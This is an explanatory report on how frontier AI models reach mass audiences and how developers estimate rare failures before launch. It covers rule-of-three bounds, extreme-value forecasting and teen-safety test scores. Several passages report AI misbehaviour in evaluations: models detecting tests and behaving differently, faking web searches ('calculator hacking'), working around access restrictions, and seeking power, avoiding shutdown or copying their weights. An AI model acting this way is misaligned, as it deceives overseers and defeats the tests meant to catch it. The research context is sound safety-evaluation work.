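# Releasing frontier AI models to the public by default: free tiers, built-in assistants and cloud partners

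## The routes by which frontier models reach the public

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-6, Google's Gemini 4 and Anthropic's Claude Fable are families at or near that level in late 2026. When OpenAI launched the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, people had to go to a website to try it. They can still do that, but AI models now also write the summaries at the top of search results, come with office and messaging software, and answer customers' questions for companies that pay to use the models. Most users pay nothing, and many never decided to use AI.

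A default is what a product does when the user or administrator changes nothing. Releasing a model to the public by default therefore means giving it to people who have done little to get it. They may have only opened a free account or typed a query into their usual search engine.

Several companies can stand between a model and the person reading its output. The developer trains the model. A platform partner offers another company's model inside its own product or cloud service, as Amazon does with Claude. A customer organisation is a business or public body that gives a model to its staff or builds it into a service, such as a bank with a chatbot on its help page. One company can have more than one role. Google, for example, trains Gemini, puts it into its own search engine and sells it to other firms.

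Exposure is the number of people who encounter a model's behaviour, whether or not they chose the model, or the number of requests it handles. The term is broader than "users". Someone who reads a reply from a bank's chatbot adds to the exposure of the model behind it, though the developer may not know that person exists.

### Four routes

The table gives the usual arrangement on each route. Individual contracts and settings vary.

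| Route | Example | Who chooses the model | Who pays | Who sees the data | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free tier | ChatGPT's free plan | The developer | The developer, which recovers some of the cost from advertisers | The developer | The developer for everyone; users can only stop using it |
| Built-in assistant | AI features in Google Search | The owner of the software | The owner, out of advertising or licence fees | The owner, and sometimes a separate developer | The owner; users only where it gives them a setting |
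| Cloud platform | Claude Fable 5 on Amazon's cloud | The customer organisation, from the platform's catalogue | The customer organisation | The customer organisation, plus the platform or the developer | The customer organisation for its own service; the platform or developer for all customers |
| Bulk deal | ChatGPT Enterprise for US federal agencies | The body that signs the deal | That body, often at a steep discount | The developer, and the body's administrators where the contract allows | The administrators for their own people; the developer when the contract ends |

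A free tier is the version of a service that anyone can use without paying, usually with a smaller model and usage limits. OpenAI's pricing page now lists unlimited text chats on the free plan, subject to "abuse guardrails", with limits on uploads, image creation and voice, according to News Wire's *OpenAI brings GPT-6 to free ChatGPT users in New Zealand* (2026), which its publisher labels as AI-written. Google offers less for free. Rijo (2026) reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that Google removed Flash and Pro from free Gemini accounts on October 9, 2026, leaving only Flash-Lite, and gave no reason in its help documentation. Four days later, Google released Gemini 4 Argon only to paying consumers.

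Free users often get a less capable relative of the frontier model rather than the frontier model itself. This is only partly reassuring, because OpenAI classes GPT-6 Luna, the model it began giving free users in October, as "High capability" in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk. Within two days in October, both companies changed which model their free users were talking to, and the users had no part in the decision.

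Built-in assistants reach people without even requiring them to sign up. Google Search has two main AI features. AI Overviews are machine-written summaries that appear above the links, and AI Mode lets the user hold a conversation with the search engine. Users used to see the summaries without asking for them but had to choose to start a conversation, and this distinction is fading. In July 2026, Google's chief executive described people adopting "one seamless search experience" across the two (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). By November, Haynes (2026) concluded in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* that both were merging with traditional search into one product. If that continues, using Google will be nearly the same as using Gemini.

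Search is the largest case, but companies also build assistants into other products. Microsoft puts Copilot into its office programs, Meta puts Meta AI into WhatsApp, and Google puts Gemini on Android phones. Vargas (2026), in *Every app on my phone has decided I need AI*, complained that apps keep offering AI to users who keep dismissing it. This is an opinion column and doesn't measure how many people feel the same, but it describes a situation peculiar to this route, in which users have come to the app for another reason (photos, music, messages) and its owner can repeat the offer as often as it likes. If the owner has licensed the model from another developer, users may not know whose model they are using.

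On the cloud route, the direct customer is an organisation. Its programmers send requests to a model running on a platform's computers and build the replies into whatever they are making. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, began selling Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and offers it in two ways, billing the customer for both (AWS, 2026). Through Amazon Bedrock, AWS runs the service and the customer's data stays within AWS's own infrastructure. Through Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic runs the service and AWS handles the login. How long either firm keeps the customer's prompts depends on the contract.

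AWS also offers a small group of customers Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model without its safety classifiers. These are smaller AI systems that check requests or replies and block or reroute risky ones. A cloud catalogue can thus hold two versions of one model with quite different safeguards. It can also hold competing developers' models, and Amazon sells OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on Bedrock beside Claude. Customer organisations have more choice of model than anyone on the other routes, but they do not control supply. Amazon later announced that Fable 5 was "available again" on AWS, so it had been unavailable for a time. The people who use an organisation's chatbot do not choose the model and may never learn its name.

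Bulk deals let a large buyer choose for many people. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, the purchasing agency of the US government, announced that OpenAI would supply ChatGPT Enterprise to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year. Telecom companies make deals for their customers. In October 2025 Google and the Indian conglomerate Reliance announced that eligible customers of Reliance's mobile network, Jio, would get a paid Gemini plan free for 18 months. Government workers get the tool from an employer, whose administrators decide what to switch on, while Jio customers get it as a perk of a phone contract and deal with Google as ordinary consumers, with no administrator. In either case, one agreement can give a very large number of people access, and they can all lose it when the term ends.

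### How many people

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on September 29, reports a "collective" audience of 1.2 billion weekly users. The figure was 900 million in late February, according to CTV News's report on OpenAI's announcement that it had passed a billion. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said on October 28 that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. Rijo gives the earlier figures as 650 million a year before and 950 million in July 2026. AI Mode in Google Search also had more than 1 billion monthly users by July, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users*.

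Adding these figures together would not give a meaningful total. A weekly figure counts only people who used the service in a given week, while a monthly figure also includes people who used it once that month and did not return. A service usually has more monthly users than weekly ones, so OpenAI's lead over the Gemini app is probably larger than 1.2 to 1. Adding the monthly figures for the Gemini app and AI Mode would double-count people who use both. By these figures, each service alone reaches about an eighth of the world's population.

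User counts also don't measure how much people use a service, and there is less evidence about that. According to News Wire, OpenAI told a New Zealand broadcaster in September that New Zealanders were sending almost 10 million messages to ChatGPT each day. The country has a little over 5 million people, so that is nearly two messages per resident per day. Message counts are often more useful than user counts for estimating harm, because each message is another chance for something to go wrong.

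The cloud route hardly shows up in user counts. Developers report it in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Alphabet said in October that other companies' and programmers' direct use of its models had reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, more than four times the level of a year earlier. Nobody can convert this into a number of people, since one programmer's automated job may use as many tokens as thousands of short conversations with a shop's chatbot. Published user counts therefore understate total exposure to frontier models by an amount that outsiders cannot work out.

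### Why developers give access away

Every reply uses computing time that the developer has to pay for, and most users pay nothing. Earlier in 2026 OpenAI reported over 50 million subscribers and more than 900 million weekly users, or roughly one subscriber for every eighteen users. It hopes to recover some of the difference through advertising. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go* presents adverts as a way to keep ChatGPT available "at free and affordable price points", and describes a plan to test them in the United States on the free tier and on Go, a cheap subscription, but not on more expensive plans. In under six weeks the pilot reached annualised revenue of more than $100 million. That is about 12 cents a year for each of the roughly 850 million users who did not subscribe, though a short trial in one country is a poor guide to what adverts will eventually earn. Advertising income grows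 with the size of the audience, which gives developers a continuing reason to widen the free tier.

Google already has an advertising business, and it openly builds AI features in Search first, "followed by monetization", as Pichai put it in a remark Rijo quotes. Revenue from Search and related services grew by 17% in the second quarter of 2026, so the new features have not visibly hurt it. Rijo notes that Alphabet's October results contain no figures for the Gemini app's revenue or for paid AI subscribers, so it is unknown whether the app covers its costs.

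Free and cheap plans also lead people towards more expensive ones. OpenAI first tried its Go plan in India in August 2025 at 399 rupees a month and brought it to the United States in January 2026 at $8 a month, according to the programmer and blogger Willison. Go has higher limits than the free plan on features such as images and file uploads, but it leaves out the stronger model that subscribers to higher plans get. People who have come to rely on the service run into these limits one at a time, and each time they are offered a plan that removes the limit.

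Employers are probably also easier to sell to when their staff are already in the habit of using a chatbot. OpenAI says more than a third of the ChatGPT messages sent in New Zealand are about work, and business customers brought in over 40% of the company's revenue earlier this year, although neither figure proves the link.

OpenAI's help page *What is ChatGPT Go?* says that subscribers can opt out of having their data used for training at any time. This means they supply training data unless they opt out, so a small payment does not by itself exempt them.

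Competition pushes in the same direction. The research firm Comscore put ChatGPT's share of American prompts across seven assistants at 70% in January 2026 and 50% in June, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. Comscore did not publish its panel sizes or margins of error, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a swing of that size in five months would worry any market leader. A default position can be worth a lot to a company in that situation. Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022, according to documents in the US government's antitrust case, largely to be the default search engine in Apple's browser. A developer that owns a search engine or a phone operating system already has such a position. Other developers must buy one or draw people to their own apps, most obviously with a free tier.

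### Three changes that can come apart

People often describe all this as AI being "everywhere", which runs together changes with rather different consequences for safety.

More people can get bad replies because more people use the models. If ChatGPT's audience doubled while its features and rate of bad replies stayed the same, twice as many people would get a bad reply, even if every new user had chosen to use ChatGPT.

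Models now also reach people who did not choose them. This can happen without a product gaining users, as when Google adds AI answers to a search engine that people have used for twenty years. People who seek out a chatbot have probably heard that it makes mistakes, but those who search for a train time or a drug dose and read whatever is at the top of the page may not notice that a model wrote it. They also cannot easily avoid the AI answers, because that would mean giving up the search engine.

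The last change is that assistants get more access to personal data and more power to act. An assistant that can read its user's email and make purchases carries risks that a plain chatbot does not, even if it has only a thousand users and all of them volunteered. Pichai says that people already use the Gemini app for "complex, multi-step agentic queries", meaning tasks in which the model takes a series of actions rather than just answering. Google plans to bring such features, including bookings and purchases, to Search next. Search would then combine all three changes by giving a very large audience, much of which never asked for an assistant, a model that can spend its users' money.

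## Estimating rare failures before a mass launch

Developers test a model on thousands of prompts before they release it, and sometimes on hundreds of thousands. The public then sends it billions. Working out what the test implies for the launch starts with a multiplication:

expected failures = failure rate × number of requests

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a service that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply. The service would produce one harmful reply a day on average. If the failures are independent, about 37% of days will have none, and some will have two or three. If the same model handled a billion queries a day at the same risk per query, it would produce about a thousand harmful replies daily.

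*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same formula and warns that the formula assumes independent requests under fixed conditions. The expected count is still correct without independence if the failure rate is measured on the same mix of requests that the launch will bring, but dependence changes how much failures cluster. The count also depends on the definition of failure. The paper uses three: harmful replies only, those plus failures to refuse, and both of these plus gibberish. A developer who wants to publish an expected count should choose the definition before running the test.

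Multiplying a rate by the number of users is easy when developers can already measure the rate in use, as with signs of distress among ChatGPT users. Before a launch, developers usually don't know the rate, and testers may never have seen an example of the most serious failures.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a tester runs n prompts and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is p and the prompts are independent draws from real use, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. When that chance is below 5%, the clean run is good evidence against p. The boundary is therefore where

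(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) credits the formula to Hanley, gives it for n above 30, and recommends it to surgeons reporting operations with no complications. Drug safety staff use it for side effects that no trial participant had, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

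Suppose a service handles 12 billion messages a week, or ten for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, and its model has passed 100,000 test prompts without a failure. The upper bound on the model's failure rate is 3 in 100,000, so there could be as many as 360,000 failures a week. The test result is also consistent with no failures at all.

| Test prompts, all clean | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a week still possible |
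|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 36 million |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 360,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 36,000 |
| 36 million | 1 in 12 million | 1,000 |
| 36 billion | 1 in 12 billion | 1 |

To bound failures at 1,000 a week, a tester must run 36 million prompts without a failure. Bounding them at one a week takes three times the service's weekly traffic, also without a failure. A single failure among the 36 million raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of prompts tested, and the tester would then need about 57 million prompts to get back to 1,000 a week. The same rule, applied to users instead of prompts, determines how many people a trial stage needs.

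No team can read 36 million replies, so another model has to grade them, and when failures are this rare, the grader's mistakes matter as much as the tested model's. A grader that wrongly flags one reply in 10,000 would raise 3,600 false alarms, which people could still check by hand. Missed failures are worse because nobody looks for them. If the grader misses half of the failures, the true bound is twice what the rule gives.

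Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a test with no failures should shift the odds between the hypothesis that a model fails at a given rate and the hypothesis that it fails at half that rate. When the higher rate is 1%, 138 clean prompts shift the odds by a factor of two and 458 by a factor of ten. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, is therefore big enough to test for harms that common. When the higher rate is 0.1%, a clean result on all 520 prompts multiplies the odds of that rate by 0.77, which is hardly any evidence. Even 100,000 clean prompts shift the odds by less than a factor of two when the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

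Kaur proposes using better attacks rather than more prompts. If a skilled campaign would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, one failed campaign provides as much evidence as about 4,400 benchmark prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. Those percentages are invented for illustration. To learn the real ones, a tester would need several models already known to be safe or unsafe, and nobody has such a collection for catastrophic harms.

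In practice, a large test can give a weaker bound than the rule of three suggests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI takes users' conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details, has the new model write the next reply, and searches the results for misbehaviour. To check this approach, they audited about 700,000 samples of GPT-5.4's real traffic for new kinds of misbehaviour. The rule of three would put the bound at about 1 in 230,000. But they assumed that the audit would reliably notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for as many as ten new kinds. Under these assumptions, the lowest rate they could reliably detect was 0.00286%, or 1 in 35,000. At 12 billion messages a week, a new misbehaviour just under that threshold would occur about 340,000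 times a week, which is almost the same figure as in the example, despite seven times as many samples.

### Forecasting from near misses

Counting failures in a test discards information about how likely a model is to fail. Two models may both refuse a dangerous request every time a tester tries it, even though one would comply once in a thousand attempts and the other once in a trillion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, uses this difference in probability to forecast failures that never occurred in the test.

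The estimate starts with each query's elicitation probability, p, the chance that the model shows the target behaviour when it answers that query once. If the behaviour is one exact piece of text, the tester can calculate p from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive token. For a broader behaviour, such as giving any correct instructions for making a given chemical, the tester has to sample many replies and count how many show the behaviour.

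They then convert each p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p but spreads out the values near 0 and 1. A probability of one in a trillion becomes −3.3, one in a million −2.6, 50% becomes 0.4 and 99% becomes 4.6. The conversion is based on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods. For many distributions, the share of cases above a given level shrinks roughly exponentially far out in the tail, so a plot of the logarithm of that share against the score is close to a straight line there.

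The line comes from the ten highest scores. With m test queries, the i-th highest score counts as one that a share i/(m + 1) of all queries would exceed. Writing S(ψ) for the share of queries that score above ψ, the tester fits

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

where a is negative, because higher scores are rarer. All the other test queries drop out at this point, since an ordinary query's score says little about the worst ones.

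To extrapolate, suppose the launch will bring n queries. The worst of them should score about as high as the level that one query in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n and solving gives

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

and p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) turns the score back into a probability. Combining the two formulas, −log p for the worst query is proportional to n raised to the power 1/a. This is the "power law" in Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, its plain-language account of the work.

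Suppose the line gives the worst of 1,000 test queries a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, with a = −4. With a million queries, −log p for the worst query falls from 13.8 to about 2.5, so that query causes a failure about 9% of the time. Testers would almost certainly have seen no failures in the first thousand queries.

The same line also forecasts what the paper calls behaviour frequency, the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, and aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of n replies shows the behaviour. Aggregate risk can be high even when every query has a low probability of eliciting the behaviour, so an attacker who can keep trying does not need a good jailbreak.

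Jones and colleagues tested the method on instructions for 19 dangerous chemicals and on three kinds of misaligned action: seeking power, avoiding shutdown, and copying the model's own weights or important information to outside systems. For the misaligned actions, they wrote 100,000 system prompts, which are standing instructions that give a model a role such as sales or medical assistant, and asked the model multiple-choice questions. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for tens of thousands, and for up to 500,000 when forecasting aggregate risk. The table compares the method's average absolute errors, on a logarithmic scale, with those of a simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to the scores.

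| Forecast | Behaviour | Error | Error of the log-normal method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour frequency, from 1,000 queries | Chemical instructions | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | Chemical instructions | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Behaviour frequency | Misaligned actions | 1.05 | 4.10 |

For dangerous information, Anthropic reports that 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is coarse, but useful to a developer whose tests have found no failures. In forecasts of the single worst system prompt for misaligned actions, the average error was 0.05 in probability, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. The gap was smaller, with errors of 0.14 and 0.18, when no system prompt in the test had pushed the probability of the misaligned answer above 50%, which is when a developer needs a forecast.

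The size of the extrapolation is a bigger worry. The experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, because checking a forecast means running the larger set as well. Going from 100,000 test prompts to 12 billion messages is a 120,000-fold increase. The paper describes going to billions as "only slightly more extrapolation on the log-log plot", which is true of the plot, but it is unknown whether the line stays straight that far out.

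### Which way the forecast errs

Jones and colleagues noticed that their forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and more so the further they extrapolated. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) explain why in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. The method assumes that the highest of 1,000 test scores is about a one-in-a-thousand score. By chance, that score may be more common or rarer, but on a logarithmic scale it is rarer on average. The fitted line therefore treats the top scores as more common than they are, and it climbs too quickly when extended. This bias has the same form for every model, whatever its failures look like. The shape of the tail adds another error, which makes the forecast too high if high scores thin out faster than the line assumes and too low if they thin out more slowly.

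A forecast that is too high can leave a safety margin, and *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, a 2026 conference abstract with the same kind of analysis, calls over-prediction "the safety-favorable direction". But both papers also describe a case in which the forecast is too low. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million is of a type that makes the model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts will probably contain none of that type, while a launch that brings ten billion will contain about a hundred. The line is then based only on ordinary prompts and doesn't account for the dangerous ones.

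This has happened in practice. Schwarzer and Niekum took real user prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast understated the risk for all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they picked because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60. The behaviour is mild and the models are small, but these are the most natural prompts on which anyone has checked the method, so a developer shouldn't count on its built-in bias for protection.

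To make the forecast more accurate, they train the model itself. They repeatedly split a set of tasks into a small test and a large mock deployment, and adjust the model to shrink the gap between forecast and outcome. In a game where the model has to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error about 60-fold. On the toxic prompts, a version that changes the model as little as possible cut it by a factor of 3.2. They have not tried this on models with more than 8 billion parameters. The training also needs examples of the rare type of prompt, so it can't help with a type that nobody has thought of.

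### Cheaper ways to measure small rates

Measuring a failure rate takes even more samples than bounding it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about a tenth of its value takes 10 million runs. Several groups have looked for ways to use fewer runs, mostly by deliberately making failures more common and then correcting for it.

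Angell and colleagues do this by making an unsafe copy of the model. They add a vector to its internal activations that pushes it towards harmful replies, sample from the copy, and give each harmful reply a weight:

weight = probability of the reply under the real model ÷ its probability under the unsafe copy

If the copy is a thousand times more likely than the real model to produce a particular harmful reply, that reply counts for a thousandth. Harmless replies count as zero. The average across all replies estimates how often the real model would give a harmful one. This technique, called importance sampling, matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

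They also found that trying each request only once can miss many harmful replies. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once with its most likely wording. After 10,000 tries at each request, it had complied at least once with 74% of them. Innocent rewording also made a large difference. For Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, the estimated probability of a harmful reply to one request was about 5 in a trillion, but for a paraphrase it was 1.5 in a thousand. A tester who had only the first wording would judge the request safe.

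This method needs the model's weights, so only developers can use it on closed models. RareTrap, described in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026), needs only the ability to send prompts and read replies. It selects the most extreme fraction of replies, explores prompts close to those that produced them, and repeats the process, then multiplies the fractions together to estimate how often a rare failure occurs. With as few as 200 evaluations, it estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, give excessively long replies. But the prompts are randomly assembled strings of tokens, and the researchers say the results don't estimate how often the behaviour would occur in real use. The results are better suited to comparing models than to predicting how often failures will occur after a launch.

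Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, study rarer outputs than the other work does. They used 8 million generations to study completions that they estimate occur once in a hundred trillion. Their experiments measured the readability of text from a model trained on simple stories, so they demonstrate the statistical method but leave open whether it can find dangerous behaviour in a large model.

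Extrapolation can also give inaccurate estimates. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) compares estimators on events whose true probabilities are known and finds that QLD overestimates the probabilities of the rarest events most. Another estimator, GA-AMLS, is less biased, but its estimates vary more.

Because failures cluster on certain inputs, Kim and colleagues could reduce the number of runs needed by learning which inputs those were. They generated about 100,000 variants of each of several school mathematics problems by changing names and numbers. In one problem about coloured balls, roughly 82% of the errors by gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, occurred on variants containing the fraction 2/7. Sampling such inputs more often, and correcting for this as before, required up to 156 times fewer runs.

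### When real use differs from the test

That clustering undermines the rule of three, which assumes independent trials. Suppose a developer builds 100,000 prompts from 500 templates with 200 variants each. If all the variants of a template pass or fail together, the test has only 500 independent trials. The upper bound is then 0.6%, or 72 million failures a week in the illustrative service, instead of 360,000. The rewording results suggest that variants don't always pass or fail together, so the correct bound is somewhere between these figures, but readers can't tell where if a report gives only the number of prompts.

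Test prompts also differ from what people send, so OpenAI's simulation uses real conversations. It usually predicted the rates of known misbehaviours to within a factor of two to five. But Williams and colleagues found no evidence that it was more accurate than assuming every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though it did better on most of the rates that changed a lot. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2. At 12 billion messages a week, the prediction implies about 200,000 weekly cases and the measured rate 4.2 million. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real systems, including the software tools the model can call, and expect better engineering to help.

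The conversations behind these forecasts came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They exclude business accounts, API use and anything with a file attached, so they offer little evidence about use through cloud partners or bulk deals. Past conversations also can't show what people will do with a feature that did not yet exist. Attackers also change their prompts once they learn what works, and Jones and colleagues did not test their forecasts against any such shift.

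A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each kind of conventional test, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was close to that for real ones. If a model behaves better whenever it detects a test, adding more prompts of the same kind narrows the bound on its failure rate in tests, not in real use.

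A developer can estimate a failure rate correctly and still not know when the failures will happen. Everyone on a free tier may be using the same model, so a flaw in it is present in all their conversations from the first hour, whereas a thousand pharmacists make different mistakes on different days. Suppose a flaw appears only when people ask about one medicine, and causes an average of 1,000 bad replies a week over a year, which a developer could have judged acceptable. If the medicine is in the news for one week and hardly anyone asks about it otherwise, nearly all 52,000 bad replies will occur in that week.

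## Errors and harmful replies in free and preinstalled assistants

An expected number of failures doesn't show who will encounter them or whether those people will notice. Free users mostly use a smaller model than subscribers do. People who see an AI summary at the top of a search page rarely open its sources. Both groups include teenagers and people in crisis, for whom a bad reply can do much more harm than a minor error such as a wrong date.

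### What free and paying users get

Until December 2025, ChatGPT sorted free users' questions by difficulty. Most went to a fast model, and some harder ones went to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before replying. On December 11, OpenAI ended this sorting for free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan. All their questions now went to GPT-5.2 Instant unless they picked "Thinking" from a menu, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. OpenAI said it wanted "to maximize choice", while Gizmodo pointed to the savings. Both explanations are plausible. Users had complained about the automatic sorting, but few people are likely to open a menu before asking a question.

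The sorting also had a safety purpose. OpenAI had said it would send sensitive conversations to the reasoning model because that model responded better to people showing signs of mental distress. OpenAI said it stopped partly because GPT-5.2 Instant had become better at handling such conversations.

In August 2026 free users got a more visible Think button and a new default model, GPT-5.6 Luna, while Plus and Pro subscribers got the larger GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, so the launch's system card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), allows a direct comparison. The scores below come from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health tests. They run from 0 to 100 and include a penalty for long answers.

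| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant (previous default) | GPT-5.6 Luna (free) | GPT-5.6 Sol (paid) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 51.4 | 53.3 | 55.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 22.9 | 28.7 | 31.4 |
| HealthBench Professional (clinicians' tasks) | 38.4 | 44.1 | 54.0 |

Luna, the free model, is less than two points behind on the main test and ten points behind on clinicians' tasks. It still beats the model it replaced on every reported measure, so free users in August had a better default for health questions than subscribers had in July.

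Factual errors show a similar pattern. OpenAI had another model with web access check the answers. On difficult medical, legal and financial prompts, Luna made over 60% fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant, much like Sol. On ordinary prompts that require many facts, Luna made only about 30% fewer errors, while Sol made about 60% fewer. A free user would therefore get roughly 70 errors on such prompts for every 40 that a subscriber got. The Next Web's *OpenAI removes the daily limit on free ChatGPT chats* gives a 62% reduction in Luna's factual errors, which fits only the medical, legal and financial prompts.

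GPT-6 versions of both models followed in October. Neither is OpenAI's best model, and the company's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* presents them as faster, more affordable relatives of GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Luna scored 48.2 on HealthBench Professional, according to *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. That is four points higher than its predecessor's score but still lower than the score of the model subscribers had in August. Luna's average answer on this test also grew from 2,920 characters to 5,289, which may mean it leaves out less but gives the reader more to check.

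Paid AI tools are not always more reliable than free ones. Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar (2025), in *AI Search Has A Citation Problem*, gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and link. The tools got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok answered more queries correctly than the free ones, but they also gave more wrong answers because they declined to answer less often. The study tested early 2025 products on an unusual task. Still, a subscriber who takes the price as a sign of accuracy may check the answers less.

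### GPT-6 Luna and the under-18 tests

OpenAI began moving subscribers to GPT-6 Sol on October 7, 2026, and free and Go users to GPT-6 Luna the next day. The accompanying system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), includes tests of how the models treat users under 18, which OpenAI had introduced in August. The tests use difficult examples derived from real conversations, some of them adversarial, on subjects where teenagers face special risks, including sexual content, eating disorders, age-restricted goods and emotional reliance on the chatbot for companionship or support. A higher score means the model followed OpenAI's rules for teenagers more often.

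华尔街见闻 took the scores in the table from the October card. According to the same article, GPT-6 Luna also did significantly worse on the under-18 test of sexual content, where GPT-5.6 Luna had scored 0.984 in August.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Under-18: emotional reliance | 0.927 | 0.734 |
| General: self-harm | 0.932 | 0.901 |
| General: gore | 0.867 | 0.812 |
| General: sexual content | 0.971 | 0.899 |

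If each score is the share of acceptable replies, the failure rate on emotional reliance for teenagers rose from 7.3% to 26.6%. Subscribers would not have avoided the problem, because Sol also got significantly worse on emotional reliance, sexual content and age-restricted content.

According to News Wire, OpenAI replied that staff had reviewed the failures by hand and found that "the disallowed responses were generally low severity". It said the new models more readily give information about self-harm when asked, but also direct the person to professional help. It also said that the emotional reliance test reacts too strongly to friendly nicknames such as "bro" and "bestie", and that the scores leave out an extra filter that checks replies to younger users. OpenAI added that the test prompts are hard cases, so the scores don't represent rates in normal use.

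The last point is right, so 26.6% cannot be multiplied by the number of teenage users. The nickname explanation may account for much of the fall in emotional reliance, but OpenAI would need to rescore the test without those cases to show how much. That explanation does not apply to sexual content, where the defence rests on low severity and the filter. The filter depends on ChatGPT identifying the user as a teenager. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* explains that users go into the teen version automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18. A 15-year-old who claims to be 20 and writes like an adult may get neither the filter nor the stricter rules.

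An outside test of the whole product found that some of these protections worked. The Youth AI Safety Institute, which publishes through the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts before and after the teen version launched in August. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's refusal of explicit sexual roleplay held up, but that no parental alert arrived when testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent. The institute rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. It published the assessment on October 7, the day before GPT-6 Luna began to reach free users, so the results provide little evidence of whether the filter makes up for Luna's lower scores.

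Other results improved in October. Both models resisted multi-message jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, at every level of attacker effort. They made fewer factual errors on nearly every measure, including medical, legal and financial questions, and were less deceptive. When users tried to override a service's instructions, Luna kept following them 99.79% of the time. In tests of whether a model works around access restrictions, Luna did so in 15.9% of cases and Sol in 28%, both lower than before. OpenAI doubts how well the access-restriction tests reflect real behaviour, because the models increasingly recognise tests and sometimes use the artificial setting as a reason to break the rules.

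A lower test score does not always mean worse replies in use. In August tests where simulated users held long conversations about self-harm, OpenAI's Sol kept to policy in 90.1% of its replies and Luna in 91.1%, compared with 96.7% for the previous default model. Yet OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried Sol on live traffic, and said it would investigate the difference. Readers have reason to want the figures behind the live results, because OpenAI both makes the product and measures its live performance.

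The October 7 scores may also be out of date. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a further update to the GPT-6 Luna system card on October 29, three weeks after launch.

### Wrong answers in search and news

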